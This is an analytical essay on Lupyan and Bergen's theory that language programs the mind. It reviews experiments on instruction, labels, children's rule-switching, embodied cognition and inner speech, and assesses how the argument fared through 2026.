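# Gary Lupyan and Benjamin Bergen on how language programs the mind

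## Training and programming in the 2016 paper

*How Language Programs the Mind*, by Gary Lupyan and Benjamin Bergen, is a theoretical paper about what language does for thinking. Lupyan is a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who studies how words affect perception and categorization. Bergen is a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies how people understand meaning. The paper draws on conversations at the Konrad Lorenz Institute's 2012 workshop on the origins of communication. *Topics in Cognitive Science* published it online in 2015 and in print in April 2016, so both dates are used.

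Lupyan and Bergen distinguish two ways of getting someone to do something new. Training changes behaviour step by step, through reward, error and repetition, and it works on both animals and people. Programming, in their sense, works through instructions. A speaker says what she wants, and the listener immediately adopts the right task set, the mental configuration that determines what to attend to and how to respond. They call this capacity "programmability" and argue that humans have it because they learn and use language.

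Lupyan and Bergen think words help to make concepts as well as name them, and that speakers use words to steer other people's minds and their own. They oppose the view, which they find in the work of psychologists such as Paul Bloom and Lila Gleitman, that words attach to concepts people already have. On that view, a child who learns "dog" is learning what to call something she could already think about, and language serves mainly to pass around ideas that all humans share.

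They credit older versions of this idea. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that people internalise verbal instructions and use them to guide their own behaviour. The philosopher Andy Clark described language as a "computational transformer" that lets a brain good at completing patterns solve problems it otherwise couldn't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it a "cognitive autostimulator", a way for a mind to set off its own thoughts.

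### The macaques of Surat Thani

Lupyan and Bergen open with a school in southern Thailand where trainers teach pigtail macaques to gather coconuts from palms up to 80 feet high. A trainer first coaxes the monkey to touch a coconut, then to start spinning one, and rewards each small step until the monkey can twist ripe coconuts off their stalks. Elementary training takes three to six months. Some monkeys go on to "secondary school" and "college", and a successful graduate can gather up to 1,500 coconuts a day.

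One sentence is enough to tell a person to pick coconuts. She will never climb as well as a macaque, and she may pick her first coconut badly, but she knows the goal from the start. Conveying that goal is perhaps the most laborious part of training a macaque.

The contrast between training and programming is limited, because instruction replaces only the part of training that involves learning what to do. The learner still needs practice to gain the skill. Lupyan and Bergen give the example of a child at a busy road, where trial and error is dangerous. "Look both ways before crossing the street" gives the child the objective in a few words, but the automatic habit can take a long time to form.

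Programming also depends on slow learning, which is why the paper separates two timescales. Over years, learning a language shapes a person's concepts and makes them more like those of other speakers. For example, children are often slow to divide the range of colours into the categories their language names. Once they have done so, someone can immediately direct their attention to colour by telling them to look for the red berries and not the blue ones. This fast effect depends on the slow one because nobody can follow an instruction in words they have not learned, or that they understand differently from the speaker.

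Lupyan and Bergen also don't attribute the difference between species to special human brainpower. Grey parrots and chimpanzees that have learned symbols from people seem to gain some of the same advantages. Lupyan and Bergen bet that other animals lack language because they had less use for it than humans, who had become unusually cooperative. They present this evolutionary account as a story, "and it is just that".

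### What instructions are for

The paper describes four functions of programmability, and the evidence for them is uneven. Teaching is the most straightforward. Besides stating goals, a teacher can use words to choose which examples a learner meets, to correct an error as it happens ("no, not quite so hard"), and to find the belief behind an error. When Lupyan was learning to fly, he made a mistake, and his alarmed instructor asked what he had been thinking. His answer showed that he was wrong about what the action would achieve. The instructor corrected that belief, whereas reward and punishment would have addressed only the action.

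Lupyan and Bergen concede that learners can also pick up coconut gathering or road crossing by imitation. They answer that imitation is error-prone even in good conditions, and cite chimpanzees, which learn nut-cracking from one another in a slow and fragile way. That is weak support, because a chimpanzee's trouble with copying is a poor guide to how much a human child could learn by watching. Their evidence is stronger for instructions that people give themselves. Saying a target's name aloud can help a person find it in a cluttered scene, and tasks that occupy silent speech make it harder to switch between activities.

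Another function of language is to align categories, so that people who instruct one another share the concepts the instructions rely on. Lupyan and Bergen give the example of people blind from birth, who have never seen a colour but can report that the sky is typically blue and that purple is closer to blue than to green. They cite a 1978 study by Marmor, which found that blind people's judgements of how similar colours are to one another are very close to those of sighted people. Blind people could have learned this only from the speech of others. This shows that language can teach the structure of a domain to someone with no other access to it, but it leaves open how much colour words add for people who can see. Exact number is a better case for the wider claim. Dogs look alike in many ways, whereas eighteen coconuts and eighteen days share nothing perceptible. Lupyan and Bergen cite research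 in Amazonia on numerical thinking without number words as evidence that a concept like "exactly eighteen" depends heavily on having a word for it.

People also use words to bring to mind things that are absent, new or unreal. A sound that reliably accompanies a shape can bring the shape to mind, even for a trained animal, and a vocabulary is a very large set of such cues. Instructions go further because they can describe something nobody has encountered. Lupyan and Bergen's example is a task, reported by the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith in 1990, in which children are asked to draw a person who does not exist. Children under five tend to exaggerate parts of an ordinary figure, while older children add an extra head or wings. Lupyan and Bergen leave it to further research to determine whether language gives the older children this freedom.

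### Same or different, without being told

The remaining function is the learning and use of abstract relations. Experiments on this function bear most directly on the contrast between training and programming. Suppose a person sees two pictures and has to press one button if they are the same and another if they differ. Adults who hear that instruction find the task trivial. To test whether they already have the concepts "same" and "different" and simply apply them, experimenters can withhold the instruction and let people work out the rule from feedback.

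A learner can tell large displays apart by their variability, without using the same-different relation. In *Entropy and Variability Discrimination*, Young and Wasserman (2001) showed college students displays of 16 line drawings, of things such as a brain or a clock, and had them classify each display with one of two responses. Some displays contained many identical items and others few. Variability can be measured as entropy, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the types of item in a display, where *p* is the fraction of items of each type. Sixteen identical drawings have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4. Across two experiments, the students' accuracy and reaction times indicated that they used entropy to tell displays apart. In *Effects of number of items and visual display variability on same-different discrimination*, Castro, Young and Wasserman found that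 people sometimes respond as pigeons and baboons do after training on a similar task.

Two-item displays offer much less of this help, since their entropy is 0 when the items match and only 1 when they differ. Castro and Wasserman (2013), in *Humans deploy diverse strategies in learning same–different discrimination tasks*, therefore trained one group of people on 2-item displays and another on 16-item displays. Participants had to learn which of two arbitrary responses was correct, without any mention of sameness or difference. In the 2-item group, 52% did not learn the discrimination, compared with 21% in the 16-item group. Learners in the 16-item group also reached higher accuracy sooner and responded faster. Some people in the 2-item group came to treat any array with at least two identical icons as "same".

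Lupyan and Bergen use both of their timescales to explain such failures. On the slow one, learning the words "same" and "different" gives a child structured practice with the relation that she might otherwise never get. On the fast one, hearing the words later narrows the possible rules to one. Castro and Wasserman's figures support the fast explanation. The participants were adults who presumably knew both words, but half of those with two pictures failed, so knowing a word is not enough if nobody applies it to the task.

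But a person who hears "press this one if they are the same" no longer has to guess what the puzzle is about, which is the hard part. A wordless hint that pointed to the relation might have worked as well, but no group in the experiment received one. The non-learners scored lower on Raven's Matrices, a non-verbal reasoning test, which fits the idea that they had trouble finding the right hypothesis. Testing the slow half of the account, that learning the words builds the concept, would require a comparison with people who lack the words. Lupyan and Bergen do not claim that such relations are impossible to learn without language, only that word learning ensures that people learn them. Researchers have trained animals from bees to chimpanzees to respond to sameness, although responding to how varied a display is can account for some of that success.

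### Does programmability begin at two?

Lupyan and Bergen say that children change from trainable to programmable at "around the age of 2". They cite no study for that age, and the best-known research on how young children follow rules fits it badly.

Zelazo, Muller and colleagues (2003), in *The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood*, review that research and add nine experiments. In their task, the Dimensional Change Card Sort, a child has two trays, one marked with a blue rabbit and one with a red boat, and a pile of cards showing red rabbits and blue boats. The experimenter first tells her to sort by colour, then announces a new game, sorting by shape, and states the new rule on every trial. In the first study to use the standard version, every child sorted correctly before the switch. Afterwards, 65% of the three- to four-year-olds failed, while 75% of the five-year-olds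 passed.

Children who fail the card sort can usually state the new rule, which is awkward for Lupyan and Bergen. In one version the trays belonged to Ernie and Big Bird. A child would say that rabbits go to Ernie in the shape game and then, on seeing a red rabbit, assign it to Big Bird. Children also told a puppet it was wrong when it switched correctly, so the trouble is not in stopping a practised hand movement. They may know the rule less well than it seems, since they often gave wrong answers too when the question mentioned both features ("Where do the red trucks go?"). But they had heard the instruction and could repeat the gist of it, and it still did not put them into the new task set. The old one can last a long time. Garcia and Dick (2013), in *Stuck in the moment*, gave preschoolers the card sort, waited a week or a month, and then gave them the second rule again. Even after a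 month, 70% went on sorting by the first.

Younger children have difficulty even with a single pair of rules. Zelazo and colleagues describe an experiment in which children aged 31 and 33.5 months had to put things found inside the house in one box and things found outside in another. The children knew that a snowman belongs outside, but they could not sort by the rule. A later group of 32-month-olds also failed, despite reminders and stickers for correct answers.

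A defender of the paper can answer that three-year-olds have trouble because they are already running one program. Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond (2003), in *Helping children apply their knowledge to their behavior on a dimension-switching task*, tested 119 children of three and four, and 96% sorted every card correctly under the first rule. The children had practised on a few cards with corrections, so their success was not due to instruction alone, but the whole session took about ten minutes. Being told the rules also matters at this age, since Zelazo and colleagues mention three-year-olds who received the inside and outside cards without the rules and failed to form the categories. Three-year-olds find it hard to replace one task set with another that conflicts with it. Adults have a mild form of the same difficulty and respond more slowly just after a switch.

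Words can also help children switch. In Kirkham and colleagues' standard condition, the experimenter named the relevant feature of each card ("Here's a blue one"), and 42% of the three-year-olds switched. When the children named it themselves, 78% did. The groups were small (19 and 18 children), but *A meta-analysis of the Dimensional Change Card Sort* (2015), which pools 69 reports, also found that switching tends to be more common when children do the labelling. This is close to Vygotsky's idea, since the child's own speech worked better than the adult's. In *Dynamic Field Theory of Executive Function*, McCraw, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) followed 20 children from 30 to 54 months of age to test a model in which learning labels for dimensions such as colour and shape drives progress on the card sort. If the model is right, children become programmable gradually, as their vocabulary grows.

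Children of this age have trouble switching to a new rule whether they are told it or learn it from experience. In *Age Three*, Wan, Cai and Li (2024) hid candy in patterned boxes and let children aged 33 to 42 months discover from feedback which kind of box held it, then changed the rule. About 20% of those under three and 50% of those over three passed both rounds.

This defence supports the idea better than it supports the age of two, because a conflict with an earlier game cannot explain why children of two and a half fail at their first pair of rules. Other parts of the capacity appear well before two. By 12 months infants understand familiar words for objects that are out of sight, according to the research that *Semantic priming supports infants' ability to learn names of unseen objects* summarizes. *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information to Update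 an Agent's False Belief* reports earlier work showing that by 16 months they can revise their picture of a scene when an adult tells them that the dog is now on the table. Children can follow a pair of spoken rules at about three, and can drop them for a conflicting pair at four or five. Lupyan and Bergen's abstract places the transition "sometime in early childhood", which fits the evidence better than an age of two.

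## How words are said to change mental states

When a child follows a spoken rule, a string of sounds has prepared the child for a task. Lupyan and Bergen consider two accounts of how this happens. On one account, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Jerry Fodor, people think in a language of thought, an inner code of abstract concepts that is separate from both natural language and perception. In this view, concepts come from evolution and experience, and a word such as "coconut" merely activates one. Speakers can use words to manipulate the concepts in one another's minds, but language doesn't add any new ones.

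Lupyan and Bergen prefer the other account, in which words act directly on sensorimotor representations, the mental states that people also use to perceive and act. The word "coconut" puts a listener into something like the state that seeing or handling a coconut would, with no inner code in between. They claim that language helps to build the abstract, recombinable concepts that Fodor takes for granted, but not that people think in English or Thai.

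Suppose you are looking for Bill in a crowd and a friend tells you he is wearing a red hat. Lupyan and Bergen hold that the sentence immediately retunes your visual system. A defender of the language of thought can reply that the sentence changes a belief about Bill, and the belief guides your eyes. Earlier experiments by Lupyan provide better evidence for Lupyan and Bergen's view. Hearing the name of a target improved people's search even though they already knew what to look for, so the name must have helped in some way other than by giving them new information.

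Lupyan (2012), in *Linguistically Modulated Perception and Cognition*, had already proposed that words alter perception as it happens. One of his examples is a 2007 experiment on blue, for which Russian has separate names for lighter and darker shades. Russian and English speakers had to choose which of two colour patches matched a third. The Russian speakers were slower when both patches had the same Russian name, but the English speakers showed no such pattern. The effect disappeared when the Russian speakers did a verbal task at the same time. Gleitman took results of this kind to mean that language leaves perception itself unaltered. Lupyan answered that if words influence perception from moment to moment, the influence should stop when language is occupied with something else. The disappearance of the effect is consistent with both interpretations.

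### "Dog" and a bark

In a 2012 experiment by Lupyan and Thompson-Schill, people heard either a label, meaning a word used as the name of a category, or a sound that goes with the same thing. They then saw a picture and indicated whether it matched. They responded faster after hearing "dog" than after hearing a bark. If the word and the bark both called up one abstract concept, they should have prepared listeners equally well to recognize a dog.

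People might simply have more practice with the word. To test this, Lupyan and Thompson-Schill invented "alien musical instruments" and taught people either the instruments' names or sounds, to the same standard. The names still gave faster responses.

In *Verbal and Nonverbal Cues Activate Concepts Differently, at Different Times*, Edmiston and Lupyan (2013) explain the gap by how each cue relates to its source. They call a bark a "motivated" cue because its sound depends on the animal that made it. A large dog, for example, has a deeper bark. The word "dog" is unmotivated, since a deep voice saying it gives information about the speaker and not the dog. The word therefore refers to dogs in general rather than to one dog, here and now, as a bark does.

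Their experiments support this only in part. In the first, 14 students heard a label or a sound and saw a photograph one second later. They responded in 609 milliseconds on average after labels and 639 after sounds, and labels helped most with typical pictures. But the sound of a revving chainsaw did not make people quicker to recognize a chainsaw in use. In a second experiment, with 56 students, pictures that fitted the sound did have an advantage when the two came together, but a delay of 400 milliseconds removed it. Typical pictures also gained as much from sounds as from labels in this experiment, which weakens the idea that words are special in evoking what is typical.

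Edmiston and Lupyan's fuller 2015 paper compared kinds within a category. According to the materials listed in *Replication of Study 'What makes words special?'*, it used two distinct sounds for each of six categories, so a guitar sound could go with an electric or an acoustic guitar. Lupyan and Bergen take the results to show that sounds call up particular members of a category at particular times, while words call up something closer to a prototype.

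The label advantage itself has held up. *Infants' conceptual representations of meaningful verbal and nonverbal sounds* reports that adults recognized objects faster after words than after sounds, though no more accurately. In *Deconstructing the Label Advantage Effect*, Van Gils, Montero-Melis and colleagues (2021) found the advantage again in Dutch when they repeated the 2012 experiment with 63 people instead of 14.

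Van Gils and colleagues dispute the explanation, however. The comparison is fair only if words and sounds fit the pictures equally well, and the 2012 paper had reported that they did. The team asked 40 people to imagine what each cue brought to mind and then rate how well a photograph matched it. With ordinary photographs, nouns scored 4.5 out of 5 and sounds 3.9. With photographs of things in action, such as a barking dog, sounds scored 4.24 and nouns 4.16. In a further experiment with 91 people, nouns still had an advantage with the action photographs, but a smaller one. The team concludes that speed depends on how well a cue fits the picture, whether or not the cue is a label.

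Their own data limit that conclusion. Fit accounted for the advantage of nouns over verbs and over imitations such as "arf-arf". The advantage over real sounds remained in the second experiment even after they allowed for fit, although the model with fit alone did best in their overall comparison of statistical models. The result also weakens Lupyan and Bergen's case less than it first seems to. Nouns fit ordinary pictures better because a word like "dog" brings a typical dog to mind, which is roughly what Lupyan and Bergen say. But people were slower to respond to "dog" when the dog in the picture was barking, which counts against the stronger claim that the word leaves the details of any particular dog open.

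### How "chair" comes to cover every chair

Lupyan and Bergen trace the power of labels to the way people learn them. A child hears "chair" used for many particular chairs, such as highchairs and office chairs. Some features, such as a seat at a certain height, are almost always present, while others, such as a squeak or a green cushion, vary from chair to chair. The word becomes more strongly associated with the features that are typical of chairs and distinguish them from other things, and loses its association with the incidental ones. Eventually it can evoke a categorical representation, a mental state that includes what is typical of a category and leaves out the details of any one member. Seeing an actual chair does this less well because the person always sees that chair's details too.

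The same property makes words useful for giving instructions. Someone who mimes gathering coconuts has to climb in a particular way and hold an imaginary coconut of a particular size, and the learner cannot tell which of these details matter. The instruction "Climb the tree and gather some coconuts" leaves these details out.

A mental state with typical content seems hard to call perceptual, since a perceptual state ought to be of something in particular. Lupyan and Bergen reply with research on canonical views, the familiar or informative angles from which people tend to picture an object. Unless the context suggests otherwise, a word evokes a sketch of a typical case, with shape, size, orientation and perhaps colour, but little finer detail. The sketch is made of perceptual material even though its content is typical.

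This works well for chairs and dogs. It is less clear what the sketch would be for "eighteen", since by Lupyan and Bergen's own account things that come in eighteens share no perceptual feature. They suggest that a concept may become more abstract the more a person's experience of it comes through language. People blind from birth fit that suggestion, since they know from speech which colours are alike. But they can know a good deal about colour without ever having seen it, which is awkward for a theory that builds meaning out of perception.

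### Unripe bananas and spinning coconuts

A word's effect also depends on its context. Lupyan and Bergen cite a 2009 study by Connell and Lynott in which reading that the bananas Mark bought looked ready to eat appeared to bring yellow to mind. The effect disappeared when the bananas were not ready to eat. If "banana" carried a fixed bundle of features, yellow would come to mind every time. Lupyan and Bergen therefore treat a word as a cue that moves the mind from one state to another. Because the result depends on the prior state as well as the word, they doubt that words have an unchanging core of meaning.

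An instruction usually has several words, and the listener has to combine them. A person may know about spinning and about coconuts without ever having heard "spin the coconut". According to Lupyan and Bergen, it helps that the phrase has a familiar form, with a verb for an action followed by the thing acted on. Grammar works as a recipe for combining the parts into a simulation, a sensorimotor representation of the whole event. Word order matters too, since "You handed Andy the pizza" and "Andy handed you the pizza" contain the same words but describe opposite movements.

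Lupyan and Bergen say that grammar only "partially" solves the problem of combination. This concession matters because a main attraction of the language of thought is that it explains how people combine concepts in new ways so easily, since symbols in a code can be rearranged freely. To match it, the rival account needs evidence that listeners assemble simulations from sentences. For the pizza sentences, they cite a 2002 study by Glenberg and Kaschak.

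### Does understanding need the body?

That study belongs to research on embodied cognition, the view that understanding words draws on sensorimotor representations. Lupyan and Bergen cite evidence that reading "eagle" produces activity in visual circuits that reflects an eagle's shape, and that reading "stumble" activates motor circuits. In 2008 Mahon and Caramazza objected that such activity may be a by-product. A reader might first grasp an abstract meaning, and activity might then spread to sensory and motor circuits without contributing to understanding.

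Lupyan and Bergen answer that perceptual and motor information appears as early as 100 milliseconds after a word begins, and that interfering with perceptual or motor resources makes people slower, and sometimes less accurate, at understanding words that involve them. The interference evidence is stronger because it tests cause and effect, while a by-product can also appear quickly. Brain stimulation can test cause and effect too. *Design Features for Linguistically-Mediated Meaning Construction* describes an experiment in which people read words such as "punch" or "kick" and then received a magnetic pulse over the brain's arm or leg area. They understood arm words faster after a pulse to the arm area, and leg words faster after a pulse to the leg area. Even so, a defender of abstract concepts can reply that activity spreads in both directions, so stimulating the motor system also affects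 a concept stored elsewhere.

Glenberg and Kaschak's study has not held up well. They asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand toward or away from the body. People were faster when the movement matched the one described in the sentence, a result known as the action-sentence compatibility effect. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, and responses averaged about 1,766 milliseconds.

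Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), including Glenberg and Bergen himself, tried to reproduce the effect in 18 laboratories, with 1,278 participants after exclusions, in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. Participants held down a key while they heard a sentence, then released it to reach for another key nearer to them or farther away. After sentences about movement toward them, native English speakers took an average of 1,928 milliseconds to release the key when their movement matched the sentence and 1,929 when it did not. No laboratory found a reliable effect. Before collecting data, the team agreed to treat any effect under about 50 milliseconds as negligible, and the average effect was well below that.

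The team did not repeat the 2002 experiment exactly, but used a later version of the task with spoken sentences. However, an earlier series by Papesh included two close replications of the original, and both failed. Morey and colleagues conclude that the failure to replicate undermines similar behavioural studies but has no clear implications for brain imaging or for experiments with different methods. *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* describes imaging evidence that action verbs activate motor areas in some conditions but not in others. This fits the idea that context shapes meaning, but it also suggests that people can understand an action verb without much help from the motor system.

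Much of the 2016 argument would hold even without this evidence. The contrast between training and programming depends on what instructions achieve, as when two words make a puzzling picture task easy, not on what concepts are made of. The label experiments used pictures and did not measure movement. Van Gils and colleagues, who reject the idea that the mind gives labels special treatment, accept that words can affect early stages of vision. *Spoken words affect visual object recognition* reports that words in a first or second language affect visual processing differently from the way natural sounds do.

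The case against a language of thought is weakened more. Words might change what people see through an abstract store of concepts. The label advantage is consistent with this if the word "dog" and the sound of a bark activate different contents in that store. The study that Lupyan and Bergen cited for the proposal that grammar assembles bodily simulations no longer supports it.

### Language as a control system

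Lupyan and Bergen end by suggesting that language evolved as a control system, a means for people to direct their own minds and one another's. They doubt that a need for communication explains it, because other primates already communicate well enough with postures, facial expressions and calls. In their account, early humans were unusually cooperative, which favoured anything that made teaching and coordinating easier. Words helped with both because they strip away irrelevant details and give a community largely the same categories. They also let knowledge pass between generations with less distortion, which in time made larger institutions possible.

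Lupyan and Bergen draw supporting evidence from animals that people have taught to use symbols, including bonobos, dogs and a grey parrot. Critics often call these attempts failures because no animal learned a full language, but Lupyan and Bergen find it more interesting that symbols seemed to improve the animals' thinking. The parrot worked out how many things a number word stood for from the word's place in the counting order. Chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" could match pairs of objects by whether the items within each pair were alike.

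Such results fit the conjecture that other species lack language because they had little use for it. But the animals learned their symbols through long training in human company, so the results show what symbols can do for a mind that has them without explaining why a species would develop them. A system that evolved purely for communication could have brought the same benefits as a side effect.

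## How the argument fared from 2016 to 2026

Philosophers interested in abstract ideas drew on the 2016 paper. In *Language as a disruptive technology*, Dove (2018) asks how a mind built from perception and action can have concepts such as truth or democracy, which nobody can see or touch. He argues that learning a language gives a child a new tool for thinking, much as learning long division on paper does. He cites Lupyan and Bergen's view that language is a control system as one of several accounts in which words organize sensorimotor representations.

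Dove thinks earlier accounts fail in one of two ways. Some neglect the structure of language, which lets people recombine symbols freely. Others explain that structure with the kind of abstract symbols that embodied cognition was supposed to do without. He does not direct this criticism at Lupyan and Bergen by name, and it only partly fits them, since they do discuss grammar.

Dove also goes further than they do, because he treats language as a medium people can think in. He predicts that people understand some phrases through links to other words, without simulating anything. In a brain-imaging study he describes, sentences about grasping a steering wheel or "grasping the state of affairs" engaged areas involved in action, but the stock phrase "grasping at straws" did not.

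AI researchers used a smaller part of the paper. Tamari, Shahaf and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Semantics*, cite it once, for the idea that language can stand in for bodily experience that is hard to acquire. They wanted language systems to answer questions such as what happens when you put three 10-kilogram watermelons in a bag that can hold 20 kilograms before bursting. One system they tried predicted that the bag would very probably burst however many watermelons went in, even none. Other programs of the time could turn a sentence into actions inside a simulated world, but the rules of that world were fixed. Tamari and colleagues proposed that some sentences should change the rules instead, as "The bag can hold 20 kilograms" changes what will happen when someone fills the bag. They built small demonstrations in a language for writing text adventure games. Tamari (2023) reprinted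 the proposal in *What's my model inside of?*, a doctoral thesis on the environments that language systems learn from.

None of this tested the paper's argument. The relevant research belongs to a wider debate about language and thought, in which "language programs the mind" can mean that people need language to form certain concepts, that they use it to configure themselves or others for a task, or that they think in it. Lupyan and Bergen defend a moderate version of the first claim and a strong version of the second, and they reject the third.

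### Colours with and without names

Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, asked whether a category is easier to learn when its features are easy to name. In their first experiment, 50 people sorted circles into two boxes over 24 trials, learning from feedback which circles went where. Each circle had three coloured slices, one of which always indicated the correct box. Half the participants saw colours that are easy to name, such as blue and orange, while the others saw colours that are harder to name, such as a murky mustard.

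To find out which colours were easy to name, Zettersten and Lupyan used an online survey in which 134,727 people had named colours. They scored each colour with Simpson's diversity index, the probability that two answers picked at random are the same:

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of answers and nᵢ is the number of times people gave the *i*th name. If six people say "red" and four say "pink", D is (30 + 12)/90, or 0.47. The easy colours scored between 0.65 and 0.73, and the hard ones between 0.05 and 0.13.

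People with the easy colours sorted 84.0% of the circles correctly, against 67.7% for people with the hard colours. Zettersten and Lupyan then repeated the experiment with a new pair of easy colours that were closer together than the hard pair, and the gap shrank, with scores of 82.7% and 75.0%. Across both experiments, 18 people still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong in the last block, and 16 of them had the hard colours.

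Colours without good names also tend to be duller, which might make them harder to learn. But the advantage for easy-to-name colours remained when Zettersten and Lupyan chose colours that were more alike in dullness. Dull colours also cannot explain the result of the last of their seven experiments, in which 119 people learned categories of tangram figures and the hard-to-name figures were the easy-to-name ones rotated. The advantage was smaller in that experiment, about half a standard deviation, and rotating a figure can make it less familiar as well as harder to name.

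These experiments are mainly about configuring a task. Both groups could see the colours and tell them apart, so nobody lacked the concepts. A name seems to provide a compact guess to test, since "it's the red ones" comes to mind more easily than a rule about a pinkish-purplish shade. That fits Castro and Wasserman's finding that adults who know the word "same" often miss a rule about sameness when nobody mentions it.

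*Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 90 adults and 97 children aged four to six. In the final block of training, easy names helped the adults by about one standard deviation and the children by a little over half of one. Children who knew more of the difficult colour words did better with the difficult colours. This fits the idea that learning a word makes later learning easier, but children who pick up rare words may also be quicker to learn other things.

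In *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?*, Lupyan and Zettersten point out an important limit: all these categories follow a rule, whereas many everyday categories have members that only loosely resemble one another. Dogs and chairs, Lupyan and Bergen's favourite examples, belong to the second group.

### Telling compared with showing

Lupyan and Bergen had little evidence that instruction works better than imitation in people. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared telling with showing in a two-player online game. The learner moved around a screen collecting coloured shapes, some of which added a point and some of which took one away, but could not see which were which. The teacher could see the values but could not collect anything. After each of ten rounds, some teachers sent the learner chat messages, while others replayed the round as the learner watched.

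In the simplest version, one feature decided an object's value, so all blue shapes might be good. Harder versions combined features, so only filled pink shapes and hollow blue ones might be good. At the end, the learners gave the value of all eight kinds of object. Among 208 pairs, those who used language did better overall, and their lead grew as the rule became more complex. Learners who had only watched tended to settle on a rule simpler than the real one.

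In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers saw which objects were good but not their colours or shapes, so they could write only things like "top left". Their learners did much worse than those whose teachers could see these features, and even with the simplest rule they scored fewer points than learners who watched a demonstration. Demonstrations remained almost as effective, because most teachers simply collected the best objects they could reach. An earlier study, *Show or Tell?* (2020), had also found demonstration more robust than language when teacher and learner perceive different things. In that study, many teachers who could chat named the most valuable objects at once but mentioned the worthless ones late or never.

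This is good support for Lupyan and Bergen's view that instructions work because speakers share categories, but it gives less support to their choice of examples. In the second experiment, demonstration conveyed the simple rules well, and pressing a button whenever a circle appears is a very simple rule. For tasks like that, people may gain much less from words than the comparison with macaques suggests. But every learner had read instructions before the game began, so those who watched demonstrations already knew that some objects were good and that they had to find out which. Unlike the macaques, they did not have to work out what the experimenters wanted.

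### People with little inner speech

The 2016 paper also cited evidence that people switch tasks less easily when something blocks their silent speech. If people switch by telling themselves what to do next, those who seldom talk to themselves should have more trouble switching. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) tested this in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*. From 1,037 people who had answered a questionnaire about their thinking, they recruited 46 who reported little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot.

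In the switching task, participants added 3 to a number or subtracted 3 from it. In one block they alternated between the two without a cue, so they had to remember which they had just done. The group with more inner speech answered 94.6% of these problems correctly and the other group 93.2%. Both groups took about 2.7 seconds per problem. Inner speech predicted neither accuracy nor speed in any version of the task.

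The questionnaire did predict performance on two verbal tasks. People with less inner speech recalled 3.69 words in the right position from a list of five, compared with 4.19 for the other group, and were worse at judging whether the names of two pictures rhymed. Both gaps disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud. Because the groups differed in a way that matters for verbal tasks, the result for switching is harder to dismiss.

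Nedergaard suggested an explanation to the University of Copenhagen (2024): people without an inner voice may have learned other strategies. Some participants said they tapped a different finger for each operation. If so, the 2016 argument is weaker, because silent speech is only one way of holding on to a task set, even though people who rely on it do worse when they can't use it.

Nedergaard and Lupyan's study is not decisive. It could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, and they did not register their analyses in advance. People may also use words without noticing. In the group with less inner speech, those who remembered words better also tended to switch tasks more accurately without cues. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, calls the study's broader conclusion unfounded. According to *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia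 as an Example*, Lind holds that nobody has shown that people with no inner voice exist. The switching result does not depend on whether they exist, because it compares people with less and more inner speech.

The study also tested category judgments. People take longer to say that two cat silhouettes differ than to say that a cat and a dog differ, and Lupyan had suspected that silent labels contribute to the delay. It was no smaller in people with little inner speech. Either the effect does not come from language or, as Nedergaard and Lupyan also suggest, the task is too fast for inner speech to matter.

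The older evidence from blocking speech also has problems. Experimenters usually have people repeat a syllable or a string of numbers during the main task. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* questions whether this interferes only with language, since talking on a phone also makes people drive badly. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* adds that researchers use many different tasks of this kind, and that choosing a suitable one is not always easy. The switching studies partly answer the worry about distraction. Repeating words impaired people who had to remember which operation came next, but not people who saw a symbol or colour that told them. Distraction alone should have impaired both, though perhaps not equally.

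### Does thought need the brain's language areas?

The cognitive scientists Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson made the main case against a large role for language in thought in a 2024 *Nature* article, *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Part of the case rests on brain imaging, which Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) summarize in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, their reply. Hearing or reading sentences activates a network in the left frontal and temporal lobes, but working with numbers, making sense of actions and reasoning about what others believe do not. The other part is that some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, still reason well. If reasoning depended on language, the network should be active while people reason, and people who lose language should lose the ability to reason.

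This is a very strong argument against the view that language is the medium of thought, but Lupyan and Bergen do not hold that view. The imaging is weaker evidence on whether language configures the mind for a task, because healthy volunteers normally hear or read the instructions first, and the language network could have done the configuring before the test began. The evidence from people with aphasia is a more serious problem for the 2016 paper. Someone who cannot follow sentences has to grasp what a test demands in some other way, from gestures or examples. Success at an unfamiliar test would mean that an adult can adopt a new task set without words, even if years of spoken instructions have taught that adult what tests are like.

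Lupyan and colleagues accept that the brain separates language from other abilities, but argue that practice might cause this separation. Grammar and pronunciation become highly specialized as people gain skill in them, so a separation in adults does not show that the other abilities developed without language. Separate systems can also work together. Vision is not a linguistic process, yet hearing a word can make people see an object they would otherwise miss. Lupyan and colleagues also describe their opponents as giving language a "strictly communicative" role, a stronger claim than the *Nature* title makes with the word "primarily".

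Their best evidence about forming concepts comes from people who grew up without full access to language. Deaf children who have not learned a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people believe. Adults who lose their language later show no pronounced difficulty with other people's beliefs, so language may help to build this ability but not be needed for it afterwards. Number words, however, seem to remain useful for exact quantities, since people without them struggle with such quantities even in a society that counts.

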